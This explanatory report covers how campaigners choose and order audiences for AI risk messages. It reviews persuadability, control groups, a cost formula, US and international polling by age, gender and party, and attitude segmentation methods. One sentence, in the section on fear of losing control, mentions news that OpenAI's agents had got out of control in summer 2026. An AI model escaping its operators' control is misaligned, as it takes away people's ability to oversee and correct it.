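# Choosing and ordering audiences for messages about AI risk

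## What choosing and ordering audiences involves

An AI risk message is any communication meant to raise concern about harm from AI. Some people fear that AI will take their jobs, some that chatbots will harm the children who confide in them, and some that systems more capable than any human will escape control and kill everyone. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and company heads signed it. Many other people now want to give warnings of some kind.

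Nobody has the money or time to warn everyone at once, so a communicator has to decide whom to address, in what order, and with which message. These decisions depend on each other. A talk about job loss that interests office workers may be useless with a senator, and a senator may listen only after researchers have spoken up. The 2011 study *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* advises climate campaigners, who face the same problem, to choose audiences that fit their goals and resources. For some organisations, that means putting all their effort into a single group.

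The main possible audiences for messages about AI risk are the general public, which pollsters usually divide by age; people who use AI; AI researchers, who can vouch for a warning or dismiss it; lawmakers, who can act on it; and community and religious leaders, who may influence their neighbours and congregations.

### What "receptive" can mean

People use "receptive" to describe at least five kinds of audience: those that are already worried, open to persuasion, ready to act, influential, or cheap to reach. A group can fit one of these descriptions well and the rest poorly, so deciding to start a campaign with the most receptive audience may not settle which group comes first.

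Concern is how worried a person is before hearing any message. One survey question is enough to measure it, which is probably why it is so often used in place of the others. Persuadability is how much a message changes a person's view, and it can be unrelated to concern. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk on whether AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Attendees' familiarity with the subject predicted who would change their answer, but how likely they thought this outcome was beforehand did not. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts did. These groups are tiny, and everyone in them had chosen to come, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that worried people are persuadable.

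What people do about an issue is also separate from what they think and feel about it. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, that none of the three translates directly into the others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe two groups of the public in five countries as "particularly receptive" to messages about everyday harms from AI. (Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI.) The researchers chose groups that worry about AI, or feel it threatens their jobs, and that also tend to vote, protest and sign petitions. They did not give the groups a message and measure its effect, so "receptive" here means worried and active. Looking for these traits makes sense when collecting signatures, but it is a poor guide to winning over people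 who are not yet worried.

It can be better to address the people who influence those at risk than those at risk themselves. Merritt, who directs Britain's National Centre of Social Marketing, recalls a health project in Croydon, in south London, for men aged 45 to 65 who smoked or used to. The men were hard to persuade because they were fatalistic and hated going to the doctor. Their wives usually booked the appointments and were easier to persuade, because the men's coughing kept them awake.

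The last consideration is how hard someone is to reach, which depends on the available channels as much as on the person. *Precision Public Health Campaign*, a guide to health advertising on social media, gives the example of people with a family history of high blood pressure. They are the right audience for a screening campaign, but advertisers cannot select them because the platforms do not offer that information. Similarly, AI risk campaigners can pay to reach people aged 18 to 29, but they cannot select the people who would change their minds.

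### Treatment effects and control groups

Measuring persuadability requires an experiment. A researcher randomly divides people into two groups, gives the message to one, and then asks both the same questions. The group that does not get the message is the control group, and the average difference between the two groups' answers is the treatment effect. Random assignment means the groups should be alike in everything except the message, and anything else that happened in the meantime, such as a news story or boredom with the survey, should have affected both equally.

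Suppose 30% of the people in a study support a law on AI in March. Researchers show half of the participants a warning, and in April 40% of that half support the law, ten points more than in March. If support in the other half has risen to 36%, the warning accounts for only four of those points. Without a control group, researchers could not separate the warning's effect from the six-point rise that happened anyway.

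The Harvard talk had no control group, and the speaker, Nate Soares, was president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of the survey paper. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% over the evening, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. The median jumped because people chose among seven broad ranges and the middle respondent moved up one. The event took about an hour, so outside news is an unlikely explanation for the change. Politeness is more likely. Kestin and Soares grant that people who have just heard someone argue that AI threatens extinction may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. About half of the 180 or so attendees are also missing from the comparison because they did not complete both surveys. The talk probably did persuade some newcomers, but the figures don't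 show how many, or whether it would persuade people who would never have come.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) assigned Americans to read either a packet of articles warning of catastrophic harm from AI or one of four neutral packets explaining how language models or recommendation systems work. Participants answered questions before and after reading. Among those who read the warnings, agreement on the questions about loss of human control fell by 0.14 on a five-point scale. Taken alone, this drop would suggest that the warnings reassured people.

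In the neutral groups, however, agreement fell much further, by between 0.29 and 0.75, because the second set of statements was harder to accept. The researchers had changed the statements to avoid repetition. Participants first considered whether people might rely too much on AI, and later whether humans might be unable to turn it off. Hou and colleagues tested the warning group only against its own earlier answers, and found nothing conclusive on this subject. If we subtract the neutral groups' changes from the warning group's, using the published averages, the fall of 0.14 becomes a rise of between 0.15 and 0.61.

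The question of whether AI is good or bad for society kept the same wording, and the two methods roughly agree on it. Views of AI worsened by 0.40 after the warnings and improved slightly, by 0.05 to 0.13, after the neutral texts. Even this comparison is flawed, because the researchers dropped anyone who failed a reading test. That removed three of the 100 people in the warning group and as many as 38 of 200 in one neutral group, so the people left in each group may no longer have been quite alike.

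What a control group does affects what the comparison can show. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, had two control groups, a more complex design than most tests of AI risk messages use. The treatment group wrote a story, with help from an AI tool, about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of budget cuts. One control group used the same tool to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours, which separates the effect of the story's content from the novelty of writing with AI. The other read a moving story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. This second control was meant to detect demand effects, the tendency of participants to give the answer they think the researcher wants.

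Some message tests measure preference rather than treatment effects. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and had them pick the most and least compelling in each set. People may well prefer a message that repeats what they already believe, even though it does not change their beliefs.

### A working formula

With the treatment effect in hand, a rough value for an audience follows:

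value per dollar = (people reached × treatment effect × share of the effect that lasts × influence on others) ÷ cost

Influence here is the number of people who change their view for each person the message persuades, including that person. It equals 1 if nobody else changes their view as a result.

Multiplying reach by effect comes from public health, where researchers use a framework called RE-AIM. In *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction*, a study of an emergency garment in Zambian clinics, the impact score is reach times effectiveness. The framework also covers how long effects last. *Exploring the Integration of Consumer Activity Trackers* treats an individual effect as maintained if it shows over six months. Measuring the effect of an AI risk message five minutes after reading doesn't show whether it lasts that long.

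Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, made a similar attempt for YouTube videos about AI risk. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for publishing its cost estimates.) They multiply a video's views by its length and the share watched. They then multiply by weights for audience quality, how well the message comes across and how much the donor agrees with it, and divide the result by cost. A random person has an audience weight of 1, while an audience of just the US president might have a weight of a billion. By their figures, a good channel yields 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar, compared with about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement.

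The weights are guesses, and the other inputs proved uncertain too. One creator replied that his short videos should score 389 instead of 18, and he and Abramovitch then disagreed about his costs. Percy's more basic objection was that YouTube's data cover cost and watch time but don't show whether viewers understood the video or changed their minds, so the scores use minutes watched in place of the treatment effect.

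A hypothetical campaign wants more people to support a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release, and it has three possible audiences. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Audience (all figures invented) | Already worried | Reached | Treatment effect | Share that lasts | Influence | Cost | Lasting supporters gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to AI risk newsletters | 95% | 100,000 | 1 point | 50% | 1 | $50,000 | 10 |
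| People who have heard little about AI risk | 40% | 60,000 | 5 points | 40% | 1 | $40,000 | 30 |
| Local religious leaders | 50% | 500 | 6 points | 60% | 20 | $25,000 | 14.4 |

The newsletter subscribers rank last, even though they are by far the most worried and the most numerous. Nearly all of them already support the law, so a message can add almost no support. Concern is not a term in the formula, so it matters only through its effect on the other terms.

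The ranking is fragile because it depends on influence, the figure a campaigner is least likely to know. If each religious leader brought along 42 people instead of 20, the leaders would overtake the newcomers. The ranking also depends on the goal, since worried people can be a very good audience for a request even when they are a bad one for an argument. Suppose the campaign wants letters to lawmakers instead of support for a law, and its appeal makes 4% of the subscribers write but only 1% of the newcomers. If the other figures stay the same, the campaign gets 40 letter writers per $1,000 from the subscribers and 6 from the newcomers.

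The formula values each audience separately, so it leaves out the effect of order. In the example of the law, suppose that hearing religious leaders speak first makes newcomers a little more open, raising the treatment effect among them from 5 points to 6. A campaign that can afford to reach both audiences then gains 1,800 supporters if it starts with the leaders and 1,560 if it starts with the newcomers. A campaign whose money may run out after the first audience should still start with the newcomers, who bring 1,200 supporters on their own, compared with 360 from the leaders.

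The formula leaves out some considerations. *Implementation and product- and process evaluation*, a study of heart disease education, lists equity among the criteria for choosing an audience, alongside size, risk, persuasibility and access. A group may deserve to hear about a danger even if telling them does little good for the resources spent. A message can also put people off, which makes the treatment effect negative, and reaching more of them then does more harm.

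### Salience

Concern is one outcome the formula could use. Another is salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among all the issues they care about. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But when Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list, no more than 1% named the advance of computers or technology (*Most Important Problem*, April to September 2026).

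Both figures can be right. Pew brings up AI and then asks how people feel about it, so they can say they are concerned without weighing it against other problems. In Gallup's question, AI competes with prices, immigration and the government. If every American ranked AI third, nobody who named only one problem would mention it. Some worry about AI may also be recorded under other headings, since a person who expects to lose a job to a chatbot could reasonably answer "unemployment". Trippenbach and colleagues think this is common, and that the public sees AI as part of a wider set of pressures on ordinary life.

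They also argue that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions decide policy with little regard to what the public wants. As campaigners who hope to mobilise people, they have an interest in that argument, but it explains why a campaign might measure success by how high people rank AI among issues instead of how many worry about it. A message could raise the share of concerned Americans from 52% to 60% without moving AI up the list of issues they vote on. Another warning that AI is dangerous will probably have very little effect on someone who already believes it but ranks AI ninth, below rent and food prices.

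## Who is already worried about AI, and why polls disagree about age

The share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has grown a lot since Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, first asked in November 2021. It was 37% then and 38% in December 2022, but rose to 52% by August 2023. It has barely changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026, and nearly everyone else was equally concerned and excited.

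*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks these figures down by age. The overall trend has been flat since 2023, but the figures within age groups have changed a lot.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
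| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Adults under 30 were the least worried group every year until 2026, when a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time. People over 65 are still the most worried, but McClain and Park treat the two groups as equally worried. The fall among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, has received much less attention. The youngest and oldest Americans are now the most worried, and concern dips in late middle age.

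Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its full sample of 3,488, and the margin for a group a fifth that size would be about four points. The 24-point rise among the young since 2021 is far too big to be noise. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI will improve patients' health.

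### Age, period and cohort effects

Three kinds of effect can explain a trend like this. An age effect comes from growing older, as when people become warier of new technology in later life. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone at the same time, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A cohort effect comes from when people were born, so people who first used chatbots at school might see them differently for the rest of their lives.

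These effects are hard to separate because age equals year minus birth year. Anyone who knows two of these numbers knows the third, so a researcher can't hold two of them fixed and vary the other. Suppose concern rises by *a* points with each year of age, *p* points with each calendar year, and *c* points with each later year of birth. Three comparisons are possible:

- People of the same age, one year apart, differ by *p* + *c*.
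- In a single survey, people one year apart in age differ by *a* − *c*.
- The same people, a year later, differ by *a* + *p*.

The three comparisons can't determine the three unknowns, because the last comparison is the sum of the other two. Adding 1 to *a* and *c* and subtracting 1 from *p* leaves all three comparisons unchanged, so more data of the same kind doesn't help.

The Pew trend can still rule out some simple explanations, such as age alone. If only age mattered, under-30s would have answered about the same way every year, and their figure would have stayed near 31%.

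Many people in their twenties must have changed their minds about AI, because turnover in the 18-to-29 age group can't plausibly explain why the share who are worried rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. If only birth year mattered, the share could rise only as people entered and left the group. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026, most of whom were too young for the 2021 survey, make up about five-twelfths of it. If everyone else had stayed at 31%, roughly nine in ten of these newcomers would have to be worried to bring the total to 55%. The eight-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is even harder to explain by turnover. Only a twelfth of the group changes in a year, which could add eight points at most, and only if everyone who left was unworried and everyone who joined was worried.

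A period effect fits the jump in concern between the end of 2022 and August 2023 well. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group in under eight months, which is too fast for ageing or generational turnover to explain. But an event that affects everyone equally can't explain why concern then rose by 13 points among the under-30s and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64.

Something since 2023 seems to have affected young adults differently, and five years of polling can't show whether that is because they are young or because of when they were born. Perhaps AI frightens people who are looking for a first job. In that case, today's 25-year-olds will worry less once they have careers, and the next group of 25-year-olds will worry instead. Or perhaps growing up with chatbots has had a lasting effect on people born around 2000, who will still be worried at 50. Pew's results today would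 be much the same either way. The difference matters little to a campaigner planning for the next year or two, but it matters a great deal to an organisation hoping to build lifelong support among today's students.

### Surveys that disagree about age

Other pollsters find much larger differences by age but disagree on the direction. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which promotes regulation of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Age was the widest demographic split, with older voters far more concerned than younger ones. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found the reverse when they asked 2,519 adults how risky AI will be for society, in an October 2025 survey for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, also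 found the young more negative when they asked Pew's panel in February 2026 what AI will do to society over the next 20 years.

| Survey | Answer counted | Youngest group | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | More concerned about the risks than excited about AI's growth | 41% (18–34) | 73% |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 55% (18–29) | 59% |
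| Pew, February 2026 | AI's impact on society will be negative | 48% (18–29) | 35% |
| Wisconsin, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 57.4% (18–25) | 44.1% |

AIPI's report alone suggests that retired people are by far the most worried audience, but someone who had read only Wisconsin's would start with students.

Timing can't explain much of the difference between the two polls. AIPI found a 32-point gap between young and old in a survey that ended on June 11, 2026, while Pew found a four-point gap in one that began on June 22. Chance isn't a good explanation either, because AIPI's age groups contain roughly 200 to 400 people each, which allows for errors of several points but not 32.

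Wording matters much more. The best evidence is Pew's two surveys of the same panel, four months apart, in which people over 65 had the highest figure on one question and the lowest on the other. Gottfried and colleagues also asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, and age made almost no difference, with 61% to 65% of each age group agreeing.

The polls probably disagree because their questions measure different things. "Concerned or excited" is about a feeling, and older people are rarely excited about AI. Only 4% of people over 65 lean that way, so the rest can only be concerned or torn. "Positive or negative for society" calls for a forecast, which is harder to make for someone who has never used the technology. Only 23% of people over 65 use chatbots, compared with 66% of adults under 30. The older group was also more often unsure what AI will do to society, at 21% compared with 8%.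 Excluding those who were unsure narrows the age gap from 13 points to about eight, with 52% of adults under 30 and 44% of people over 65 expecting harm.

The Wisconsin gap depends heavily on where one draws the line. Respondents could also call AI "somewhat risky", and older people were more likely to do so. Counting that answer as well gives 89.2% of people aged 18 to 25 and 85.8% of those over 65. Nearly everyone of any age sees some risk, and the young choose stronger words for it. (Exactly how strong is unclear, because Eom and colleagues label the top two answers "very" and "extremely" risky in some places and "mostly" and "very" risky in others.)

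Neutral and unsure answers explain less of the age gap in AIPI's survey. A third of voters under 35 were neutral or unsure, compared with 15% of those over 65. Among voters who took a side, 61% of those under 35 and 86% of those over 65 were concerned, still a gap of 25 points.

Offering a middle answer changes the share of people who are positive about AI more than the share who are worried. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples. Pew lets people answer "equally concerned and excited", and 37% did, leaving 52% negative and 9% positive. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI will do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports similar numbers from NBC News, with 57% of registered voters saying the risks outweigh the benefits and 34% saying the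 opposite. The questions differ in other ways too, but most people who choose the middle answer would probably lean towards the benefits if pushed, so campaigners may be wrong to count them as half-convinced.

That leaves the large disagreement between AIPI and Pew in June on nearly identical questions. The most likely cause is the difference in their samples. Pew recruits its panel at random, while AIPI used opt-in panels, which anyone can join, usually for small rewards. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison because they can be especially misleading about young people. One such poll suggested that a fifth of adults under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but the figure was only 3% when Pew put the question to its own panel.

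Some people in opt-in panels click through without reading. AIPI's question had six possible answers, of which two were concerned, two excited, and two neutral or unsure, so random clicking would produce equal thirds. Voters under 35 came fairly close to that, with 41% concerned, 26% excited and 33% neutral or unsure. This is only grounds for suspecting careless answers, because mixed feelings would produce the same pattern and AIPI gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. AIPI also surveyed likely voters, and young people who plan to vote may well differ from those who don't. The type of panel can't fully explain the disagreement between polls, because the Wisconsin study also used a commercial online panel and young people appeared more worried in it.

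Pew's figures are the safest guide to general concern about AI. They suggest that the youngest and oldest adults now differ only slightly, and that which group is more worried depends on the question.

### Fear for jobs and fear of losing control

People of different ages might also have different harms in mind. Pew has asked since 2024 whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share of under-30s who think so rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while their general concern about AI rose from 39% to 55%. These increases may suggest that young people are worried about AI because of work.

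Job fears probably explain part of the rise. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Only 3% meant themselves, and Talev notes that research puts the real share of such losses lower. The belief could still be frightening, particularly as 78% of the group thought finding a job now would be somewhat or very difficult.

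But job fears don't track general concern well in other age groups. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72%, while concern fell by nine points. People over 65 are the least likely to expect job losses, at 63%, but they are the most concerned, so something else must be worrying them. Even young people's views are mixed, as 71% of the people in Talev's poll were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier.

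Far less is known about fear of losing control of AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, but gives no breakdown by age.

AIPI breaks down answers to related questions by age. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 77% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, compared with 84% of all voters. Support for a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems was 74% among the younger group and 86% overall. Half of the younger group preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65% overall.

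If these numbers are right, older voters are more receptive to warnings about loss of control, even though younger people are at least as gloomy about AI's effect on society. But the numbers come from the same opt-in sample, and careless answers would lower the figures for young people here too. The questions are also easy to agree with. Few people would object to an off switch, and someone who agrees that Congress should deal with a serious risk may never have thought about it before. Campaigners who want to warn about extinction don't yet have good evidence on which age group already fears it most.

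The date of a survey matters more for fear of losing control than for worry about jobs. Horváth (2026), in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, a Hungarian news report on Pew's international polling, observes that worry about AI became much more prominent in public debate after the news in summer 2026 that OpenAI's agents had got out of control. All four surveys in the table above predate that news, which could have raised fear of losing control in every age group, or mainly among people who follow AI closely.

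### Gender, party, income and use of AI

Women are more worried than men in every survey that compared them, and no other difference is as consistent. The gap is 18 points in AIPI's data (65% of women and 47% of men) and six points in Wisconsin's, where 51% of women and 45% of men called AI very or extremely risky for society.

But gender predicts little about any one person. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. The survey averaged each person's worry about 16 possible harms, from scams to superintelligence. Being a woman was linked to slightly more concern, as was being spiritual. Age, income, politics and knowledge of AI made no detectable difference. All the traits together explained only 8% of the variation in concern, which is one reason some researchers group people by their attitudes instead. A study this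 small would have missed small effects, so it can't show that age has none.

The gap between the parties in concern about AI is small but has reversed. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%. By June 2026, in the Pew figures that Roser cites, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. AIPI found a similar gap, 61% to 52%, but Wisconsin found a gap of less than two points in late 2025.

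It is fair to call AI a nonpartisan issue at present, but a swing of more than 20 points in three years is very large, and it coincided with a change of president. Democrats may have become more suspicious of AI because they now associate it with Donald Trump's government, though the polls don't test that explanation. A campaign that chooses its audience by party should use the latest figures.

Income is linked more clearly to people's view of their own prospects than to general concern about AI. In a survey reported in *Poll*, by the radio station AM 1460 The Answer, about 41% of people with household incomes under $50,000 worried that AI would replace them at work, and people with lower incomes tended to worry more. Eom and colleagues found that support for industry funding of AI research rises from 46% among people with incomes under $35,000 to 68% among those with incomes of $200,000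 or more. People who expect to profit from AI, or at least to keep their jobs, have less reason to object to it.

Using AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about it. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. This doesn't show that using chatbots makes people worried. People aged 30 to 49 use them about as much (34% daily, compared with 31% of under-30s), but only 39% expect AI to harm society, compared with 48% of under-30s. Comparing age groups also can't show whether the worried people within each group are the ones who use AI.

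Evidence about individual users is thin and mixed. Stuff, a South African technology site, describes a survey of young people, some of them in Uganda, in which those who used AI more often appeared more worried about it. Daily users' biggest concerns included who owns their data. But Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that heavy internet users tend to be more enthusiastic about AI, based on a Pew survey of 25 countries.

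### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most of the countries surveyed. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, the full report on that 25-country survey, 34% of people in the median country were more concerned than excited in 2025, compared with 50% in the United States. Only Italy matched the American figure. At the low end, Axios gives 16% for South Korea and 19% for India. Women, older adults and people with less education were more concerned overall. The age result is expected with this wording, which also made older Americans look more worried than young ones in 2025.

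Horváth reports that worry is also growing among young people in many of the 37 countries where Pew surveyed more than 42,000 people between February and May 2026. Stan (2026), in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*, describes a European Commission survey of 18 member states in which fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people. American politics is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the change among young Americans.

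Even in surveys this large, the results depend on what is asked. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented Pew's survey as showing pessimism about jobs and inequality. Five days later, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported for Gallup that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones.

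Horváth reports that 76% of South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, the same share as in Australia and higher than the 71% in the United States. A year earlier, only 16% of South Koreans had been more concerned than excited about AI. Most of them evidently think that AI will destroy jobs but are not especially upset about it, so a campaign there to prove that jobs will disappear would tell people what they already believe.

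## Dividing the public into groups by attitude

Some researchers group people into segments with similar survey answers, rather than by age, gender or income. The best-known example is *Global Warming's Six Americas*, a 2009 report by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues that sorted Americans into six segments, from the Alarmed to the Dismissive. Climate campaigners have used these segments ever since, and several research teams have now tried to group people in a similar way by their attitudes to AI.

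### How researchers make segments

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, surveyed about 10,000 people, roughly 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues explain how they used the answers to divide people into segments.

The researchers began with fifteen questions designed to divide people, since a statement that nearly everyone accepts can't separate one group from another. Each question showed two opposed statements, and respondents placed themselves on a slider between them.

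Answers to different survey questions are often correlated. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may well also expect it to make the rich richer. A survey with five questions about the economy and one about children would then sort people mostly by their economic views, because of what the researchers chose to ask. Principal component analysis reduces this problem by combining correlated answers into new, uncorrelated scores called components. The first component is the weighted mix of answers on which people differ most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In Seismic's survey, the first three components accounted for 49% of the variation in all fifteen answers.

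Each respondent is now a point in a space whose axes are the components, and people with similar attitudes are close together. To find clusters, the researchers used a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the population as a number of overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = π₁ N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂ N(x | μ₂, Σ₂) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, Σ_K)

Here x is one combination of attitudes, p(x) is how common that combination is, and K is the number of clouds. For each cloud, π is its share of the population, μ is its centre (the attitudes of its average member), and Σ is its width, shape and tilt. N is the bell curve, which is highest at the centre and falls with distance. A computer starts from a guess, calculates how likely each person is to belong to each cloud, adjusts the clouds to fit, and repeats the last two steps until the fit stops improving.

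Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cloud holds 10% of people and another 5%, and that the smaller cloud's curve is three times as high at one respondent's position. The weights are 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so she has a 40% chance of belonging to the larger cloud and a 60% chance of belonging to the smaller. Seismic assigned everyone to their most likely segment, so it would count her as a full member of the smaller one. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report how many respondents had probabilities this close.

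The researchers still have to choose K. Extra clouds always improve the fit, but with too many of them the model describes the quirks of one sample. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for complexity:

BIC = −2 log L + m log n

L is the likelihood (a measure of how well the model fits the answers), m is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. Lower scores are better. With three components, each extra cloud adds ten quantities: its share, three coordinates for its centre and six numbers for its shape. With 10,000 respondents, this adds about 92 points to the score, so an extra cloud improves the score only if it lowers −2 log L by more than 92. Seismic settled on twenty segments.

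A good BIC score doesn't prove that the groups exist. If attitudes vary smoothly but their distribution is lopsided, it takes several bell-shaped distributions to approximate it, and the boundaries between them are arbitrary.

### The segments Seismic chose

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) singles out five of its twenty segments as both worried about AI and ready to act, and presents them as the groups closest to advocacy. Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of them.

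Tech-Positive Urbanites number about 20 million across the five countries, or roughly 4% of adults. They tend to be highly educated, and they follow the news and protest much more than average. Most have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They use AI heavily and are more willing than most people to let it manage their money or mentor their children. But they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

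World Guardians, about 31 million people or 7% of adults, are slightly older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and prefer traditional television news. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs, but they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Among them, 57% worry about AI decision-making in warfare, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share in any segment.

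The public as a whole ranked AI low among important problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People may still expect AI to worsen the problems they rank higher. Working with Seismic, the think tank Futurion (2026) found that people in Sweden saw war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as society's biggest problems, and expected AI to make both worse.

### Four classes of worry

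In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used latent class analysis, a mixture model for answers that fall into categories, such as "very concerned". Each class has a size and, instead of a centre and a shape, a set of probabilities for the answers to each question. The data came from 5,255 Americans whom Pew surveyed in August 2024. Six of the nine questions asked how concerned people were about particular harms, including job loss, impersonation and misuse of personal information. The other three covered excitement, trust and regulation.

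| Class | Share of adults | Usual answer about the six harms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often "not too" or "not at all" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |

Rafe and colleagues' results suggest that their classes are points on a single scale of worry, not distinct kinds of people as they argue. In three of the classes, people mostly gave the same answer to all six questions, and that answer was one step higher in each successive class. People in the Extreme Alarm class also rated speeding, drunk driving and four other road hazards as more serious than the other classes did. Rafe and colleagues see this as evidence of a general worldview, but some people may just pick the strongest answer on any subject. Seismic's segments are more useful for choosing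 what to talk about, since they differ in what people worry about as well as how much.

Demographics predicted class poorly. Rafe and colleagues call gender the strongest predictor. Men had about twice the odds that women had of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists. Being over 65 mattered about as much, but the effect of age wasn't linear. Compared with people aged 30 to 49, those over 65 had half the odds of being AI Ambivalent and 30% lower odds of being in the Extreme Alarm class. This may help explain why older people in Pew's polls were often more concerned than excited, yet less likely than the young to expect AI to harm society.

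Education made no detectable difference. Richer people were slightly less likely to be AI Ambivalent, although Seismic found more optimism among the better-off. All the traits together had a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means they don't help predict someone's class and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

### Six British mindsets

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) applied latent class analysis to a survey of 2,911 British adults from late 2025. Stone directs Diffusion, a research organisation that advises campaigners on building support for AI regulation. The study follows Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, which surveyed 1,400 people earlier in 2025. Both reports cite the climate segments as their inspiration.

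Stone describes six mindsets. Most Market Optimists are men, and most are excited about AI. Hopeful Regulators use AI just as much but want the state to govern it. Pragmatic Sceptics are well-educated, heavy users of AI who still worry about it. Nearly all Alarmed Populists are worried, and only 3% trust the government to control AI. Disengaged Traditionalists are mostly over 55, and few have used AI. Many people in the Uncertain Middle don't know whether they are excited or concerned.

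### Whether segments recur in new samples

The number of segments ranges from four to twenty across studies. Seismic found twenty, Rafe and colleagues four, Stone six and the California survey five, while Ipsos' *From Passive Recipients to Active Architects* (2026) reports four among people who use AI. The studies differ in their questions and populations, and also in the researchers' judgement about how many segments to use. In Rafe and colleagues' analysis, the BIC kept improving up to seven classes, the most they tried. They chose four because the gains were shrinking and the smallest class in a five-class model would have held only 1.5% of people.

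Their four classes held up in several checks. Leaving out any one question produced much the same classes, as did analysing Republicans and Democrats separately. But all the checks used the same survey. An earlier study by Bao and colleagues, which Rafe and colleagues summarise, found five different classes in American data from 2020, partly because it also asked about AI's benefits.

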